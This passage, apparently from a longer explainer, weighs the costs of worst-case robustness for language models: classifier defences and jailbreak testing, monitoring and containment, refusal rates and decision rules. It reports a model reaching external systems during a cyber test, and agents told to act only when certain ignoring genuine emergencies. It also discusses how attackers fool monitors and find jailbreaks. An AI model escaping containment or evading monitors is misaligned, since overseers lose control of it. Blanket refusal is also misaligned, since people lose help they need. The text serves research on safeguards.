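A developer can leave the main model unchanged and run separate classifiers to monitor it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of this approach. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model generates it, stopping it if it becomes dangerous. Both are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden topics.

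The first prototype was very robust. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak for ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it unusable as a product. An improved version covering the same subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also resisted a sample of the testers' old attacks better than the prototype had, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved version.

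Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems, all covering weapons of these kinds. Computation is relative to the oldest of the four, and a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| System | Computation | Refused traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
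| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe adds almost no computation because it applies a simple formula to activations that the main model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system averages their verdicts. Sharma and colleagues reported 23.7% extra computation for a 2025 version. If the oldest system in the table added about that much, the newest adds less than 1%.

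Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in compute relative to the most compute-intensive of the four systems, but the saving is about 29-fold relative to the oldest. They also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with a 2025 rate of 0.38%, which came from a system covering only chemical weapons. Within the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the oldest system to the newest, though the newest refuses more often than the one before it.

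Part of the earlier fall in refusals may have come from reduced robustness. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system in the table, after an average of 27 hours, whereas the prototype that refused 44% of traffic had withstood all their attempts. The newest system withstood 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. At the oldest system's rate, the 198,000 attempts against the newest would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reduction in computation is therefore much better established than the gain in robustness. The results are still good evidence that the overhead can fall a long way while the target stays roughly the same.

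The target covers only one family of subjects and human attackers with limited time. Experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks against the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attackers also lose some capability, because disguising a request tends to make the model less competent. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

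### Delay

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened the controls on its research systems. An unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI said it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

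These pauses were mainly for containment, or preventing a model from escaping no matter what it tries. That is a worst-case target, but the uncertainty set contains the model's own actions rather than messages from outsiders, so the lost weeks should not be attributed to jailbreak resistance. OpenAI has also called for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". That proposal also goes well beyond robustness.

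For products with short lives, a defence that slightly reduces performance may sacrifice less total benefit than one that takes an extra quarter to test, even though the reduction lasts as long as the model is in use. Suppose the mail assistant would save the office ten hours a week. Releasing it three months late loses about 130 hours of savings. Making it 2% less useful loses 12 minutes a week, which would take more than twelve years to add up to 130 hours, and the office will have replaced the assistant long before then.

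### Cost as the set widens

For norm balls, researchers have measured the capability lost at a series of radii, as in the CIFAR-10 table. None of these studies of language models measures the loss as systematically. Sharma and colleagues come closest, but they widened the failure specification, not the set of inputs. Their classifiers for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The same method applied to all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. This suggests that a broader specification leads to more refusals, although the two figures are defined slightly differently and the researchers set the thresholds separately. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists would be affected more than most users.

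The adjustable adapters don't show the effect of a wider uncertainty set either, because a higher setting strengthens the defence against the same attacks. To measure that effect, a developer could start from one model and one failure specification, then train separate versions to resist attackers with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 attempts. The developer would need to record each version's skill, refusals, computation and development time.

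A few widely spaced points might miss a sudden change like the one in Bertsimas and Sim's portfolio problem. Better training can keep the mail assistant's refusals low as long as the assistant can tell hostile messages from legitimate ones, but refusals could jump once the uncertainty set includes exact copies of the head of payroll's requests.

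## When is a worst-case guarantee worth its cost?

A developer who knows roughly what a wider uncertainty set costs still has to decide whether to pay for it. The case against paying has five premises:

1. The inputs that cause the worst failures are rare.
2. Protection against them affects every user, through refused requests, slower answers or weaker work.
3. A guarantee holds only for the stated set of inputs and the stated kind of failure.
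4. Attackers move to whatever the guarantee leaves out, including other companies' systems.
5. A safe system that costs more loses customers to a cheaper one, until the guarantee protects hardly anyone.

Defences burden ordinary users to very different degrees. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports tests in which simple rule-based defences preserved reasoning far better than defences that make the model reflect, and defences with several rounds could become too resource-intensive to be practical.

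Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, raises the more basic objection that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible. No method can predict well in every conceivable world, because the patterns it has learned will always fail to hold in some of them. Commenting on Redwood Research's injury classifier, he expected full robustness to be out of reach with the techniques then available. He thought it would be impossible to defend against even a fairly restricted attacker without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs. He still liked the project for what researchers might learn from it, and he has used worst-case assumptions in his own research, usually about one part of a problem at a time.

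Redwood's classifier could still be broken, although filtering hardly affected the quality of the stories. One reply to Steinhardt was that predicting well in the worst case is impossible, but doing nearly as well as the best available option in every case is a sensible aim. Never deliberately killing anyone might be a similarly sensible aim, though nobody had shown that it was feasible. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to demanding good work on every input than to banning one kind of act.

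### Rare inputs and large harms

If a system fails only on rare inputs, it is unlikely to fail by accident, but that rarity gives much less protection against people who search for those inputs. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, points out in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that attacks are also useful for measuring the risk of accidental failure. If someone trying hard to cause a failure can't do it, it probably won't happen by chance either. But he also warns alignment researchers that some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples had produced very limited progress, and advises them to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. These points support testing systems against worst-case inputs more than promising that they will withstand them.

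A rare failure can still be worth preventing if nobody can undo the damage, as in Christiano's argument. How much to spend on preventing it depends on how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do.

### A break-even sum

The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose a service receives a billion harmless requests a day, and a wider uncertainty set makes it refuse another 0.4% of them, or four million. If each refusal costs the user 5 cents, the yearly cost is

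$$4{,}000{,}000\times\$0.05\times365=\$73\text{ million}$$

If the wider set is there to prevent a harm of $10 billion, it pays when it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by more than

$$\frac{\$73\text{ million}}{\$10\text{ billion}}=0.73\text{ percentage points}$$

Cutting the probability from 2% to 1% would be worth it, but cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would not. If the probability is below 0.73% to begin with, even perfect protection costs more than it saves. The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

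| Change to the example | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Each refusal costs $1 | 14.6 |
| The harm is $100 billion | 0.073 |
| Half of the prevented risk moves to other systems | 1.46 |
| Nine tenths of it moves | 7.3 |

The 5 cents may be the least reliable figure. A user who is refused a joke loses almost nothing, but a refusal can also lead to a death. In *SentryBench*, Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026) tested agents that dispatch emergency services and send public alerts. They prove a general version of the same calculation, showing that caution increases total harm whenever the harm from the additional genuine emergencies it ignores exceeds the attack harm it prevents. When they told the agents not to act if in doubt, two of the three models acted in none of the genuine emergencies. Attack success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

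Caution could prevent few successful attacks here, because attacks seldom worked without it. The 3.7 points appear to represent one attack out of 27, and the percentages for the two larger models are consistent with samples of only eight or nine emergencies each. A targeted gate did better overall. It required a person's approval for an action only when incoming text matched a known pattern of manipulation, and the agents ignored no more emergencies than they had without it. Yusuf and colleagues say that the gate dominates caution on all three models, but on one of them caution stopped every attack, while the gate missed one worded to avoid the patterns. The experiment is a good argument against blanket caution but weaker evidence about guarantees, because the attacks came from a fixed collection and nobody searched for the worst one.

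A developer who can't put a dollar value on either error can compare them with each other. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) does this for models that refuse more often when a request has an image attached. For one model, refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by 51 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by 18. If one borderline request in 100 is really harmful, the extra caution pays only when a harmful answer is about 280 times as bad as a false refusal:

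$$\frac{51\times99}{18\times1}\approx280$$

At one in 1,000, it has to be about 2,800 times as bad, which is easy to believe of instructions for a weapon but not of a rude poem.

### When attackers and customers can switch

An attacker who meets a refusal may try another company's model, perhaps after some delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a powerful model that its developer withholds. In the illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average, with a constant chance of finding a substitute over time. They would then lack one for about 65% of the first year and 25% of the second. If the risk is proportional to the time they have access, the break-even reduction in the example rises from 0.73 points to 1.13 in the first year and 2.9 in the second.

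Restricting the model also delays defenders. In the same baseline, they need 1.43 years to find a substitute, so this gives attackers a head start. A model that refuses security questions could have a similar effect if attackers have another model but the people patching the software don't.

Casual attackers seldom have other routes, so refusals hold them back for longer. Commey therefore finds that safeguards can be worthwhile even on a downloadable model, where experts can remove them. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the value of defensive work by 13%. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing the weights with such safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of cases, and permanently controlled access was best in 18.3%. These shares aren't probabilities, and the share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% when the ranges of the assumptions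 were narrowed or widened.

Customers can also switch, and whether they do depends on who bears the loss. An office would probably pay extra for a mail assistant that protects its payroll file. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger's biological weapon. Commey models a private laboratory as counting only a share of the harm it causes. If that share is one tenth, and refusals cost the laboratory the full $73 million in revenue, its private break-even point is 7.3 percentage points instead of 0.73.

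Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety will become critical to agents' usefulness as they do more, but he expects markets to adapt too slowly. The competition premise therefore seems right for harms to third parties. It supports holding all developers to the same rule more than it supports giving up on protection. A common rule would also leave attackers with fewer poorly protected models to switch to.

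### Protection outside the model

A guarantee covers only the stated set, but the developer can change what reaches the model. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate model to people who need it. These users would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and might pay five times the usual price. Automated monitors would pick out suspicious queries for experts to read, and the developer would ban offenders and report them to the authorities.

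The monitors needn't be very reliable if an attacker has to ask many questions. Suppose building a weapon takes 100 queries and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of getting through all 100 is

$$0.95^{100}\approx0.6\%$$

Like Bertsimas and Sim's bound, this calculation assumes independence. If one attacker in ten has a disguise that fools the monitors every time, more than 10% get through. The proposal assumes that attackers can't practise against the real monitors without getting banned. They could still practise on imitations built from open models, so Redwood Research would let its own testers do the same.

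Barak also thinks detection matters more than refusal for truly dangerous uses, because an attacker needs to beat a refusal only once but has to escape detection on every query. Detection works much less well for the mail assistant, where a single hostile email can make it leak the file before anyone investigates. Barak argues that agents will need to follow their specifications even when adversaries supply part of the input. Monitoring and bans suit harms that take many steps, but a one-step harm needs either a robust model or a hard block on the action.

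Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could check whether the combined protection is enough:

1. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain for each hour of effort.
2. Separate tests estimate how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time.
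3. Experts estimate how long a novice would need to cause the harm with and without the assistant, and how much time novices are willing to spend.
4. The developer combines these estimates into a yearly risk and compares it with a limit set in advance.

For example, if the safeguards turn a six-week project into a sixteen-week one, they stop everyone who would have given up before the sixteenth week. New jailbreaks will appear, so the hypothetical developer retrains the models on them every 24 hours and commits to correcting any dangerous rise in risk within a month. The case covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it leaves out the attackers most able to find a substitute.

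### The debate on catastrophic misuse

Redwood Research's proposal began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had argued that catastrophic misuse was a reason to do more research on robustness. O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that its monitors are also models that attackers can fool. The alternative is to have people read everything. If a user sends 300 queries a month and each takes 15 seconds to read, the reading would cost $6.25 of a $20 subscription, even with readers paid $5 an hour. A monitor that could safely clear 99% of the queries would cut this to about 6 cents. Both sides agree that robustness would help, and disagree mainly about how much of it the monitors need.

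Ryan Greenblatt, the proposal's main author, considers the burden of such restrictions fairly small because they would apply for less than ten years, after which he expects AI to have made human work obsolete. He concedes that heavy restrictions could put a company at a serious competitive disadvantage, and hopes for at least national action in the United States. The burden also depends on how well a developer can separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for good reasons and 10% for bad ones. Refusing to answer burdens nine people for each one it stops, whereas an identity check might let most of the nine through. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* likewise prefers targeted measures where they suffice, but accepts that fairly blunt limits on a model's abilities can be justified when the harm is severe.

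Cybercrime is harder to separate from ordinary programming, but defenses against it may be able to fail more often. Redwood Research suggests that keeping criminal queries below 100,000 might keep the damage under $100 million, or $1,000 per query. A few hundred biology queries could contribute to a catastrophe, so the case for a near-guarantee is much stronger for biology.

Expert forecasts give a rough idea of the stakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the forecast rose to 1.25%. With compulsory screening of DNA orders and measures against jailbreaks, it fell to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. If each death counts as a loss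 of $1 million, such an epidemic would cause at least $100 billion in harm, and the break-even reduction is at most 0.073 points. Safeguards that achieved a tenth of the forecast reduction would then pay for themselves.

The forecasts concern a hypothetical capability. The package of measures also kept model weights private across the industry, so one developer's contribution could be much smaller. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing a randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory. Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

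*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends robustness research for a different reason. Some alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, and robustness looks like a good way to ease that trade-off, though the paper calls this an open empirical question. Published weights are the hardest case, and *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* describes them as the strongest objection to minimal safeguards. Because the developer loses control of the copies, the main decision is whether to release the weights at all.

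### Three rules for choosing the set

The break-even sum needs a probability, which a developer may not have. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out three common rules for choosing under uncertainty. Two of them match the average and worst-case targets used in training: expected value picks the option with the lowest average loss, and minimax loss the one whose worst loss is lowest. The third is minimax regret. If ℓ(a, s) is the loss from option a when the world is in state s, it looks for

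$$\min_a\max_s\ \big[\ell(a,s)-\min_b\ell(b,s)\big]$$

Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one available in the same state. In the following invented example, losses are in millions of dollars a year, and the chance of a serious attack is 0.5%:

| Uncertainty set | Loss without an attack | Loss with an attack | Expected loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
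| Small edits only | 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| What attackers can afford | 73 | 3,000 | 88 | 3,000 | 500 |
| All inputs | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Expected value selects the smallest set, minimax loss the largest, and minimax regret the middle one. Under minimax loss, a developer accepts a sure cost of $2.5 billion to avoid a possible loss of $3 billion, however unlikely the attack. Under expected value, the developer would switch to the middle set if the chance of an attack were above about 1%, so the rule gives little guidance to a developer who can't tell 0.5% from 2%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that no rule is best overall. A developer can safely discard any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, but choosing among the rest requires a judgement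 about which errors matter most.

The three rules would agree if an attack did a thousand times as much damage under the two smaller sets and the cost of covering all inputs stayed the same. A developer following any of them would then choose to cover all inputs. But this assumes that a developer can build the system in the bottom row for $2.5 billion. If Steinhardt is right that nobody can, that row doesn't belong in the table, and the developer has to choose one of the two smaller sets or not deploy the system.

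Minimax regret works better when some demands are impossible to meet, because a state in which every option does equally badly adds no regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this rule in training. An adversary picks the mix of environments that maximizes the agent's expected regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. The adversary therefore gains nothing by picking environments in which no agent could succeed.

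Minimax regret can also recommend a mixture. Suppose the looser of two versions of an assistant would bring between 40 and 100 units of benefit, and the stricter version between 60 and 70. Minimax loss picks the stricter version because its minimum is higher. Minimax regret picks the looser one, because it can fall short of the stricter by at most 30 units, while the stricter can fall short of the looser by up to 40. If the developer can divide the users, minimax regret gives the stricter version to 30/70 of them, or 43%. A medical planner can divide patients between two treatments this way. With an assistant, attackers would sign up for the looser version, so the developer would have to control who gets it, for instance by requiring an identity check.
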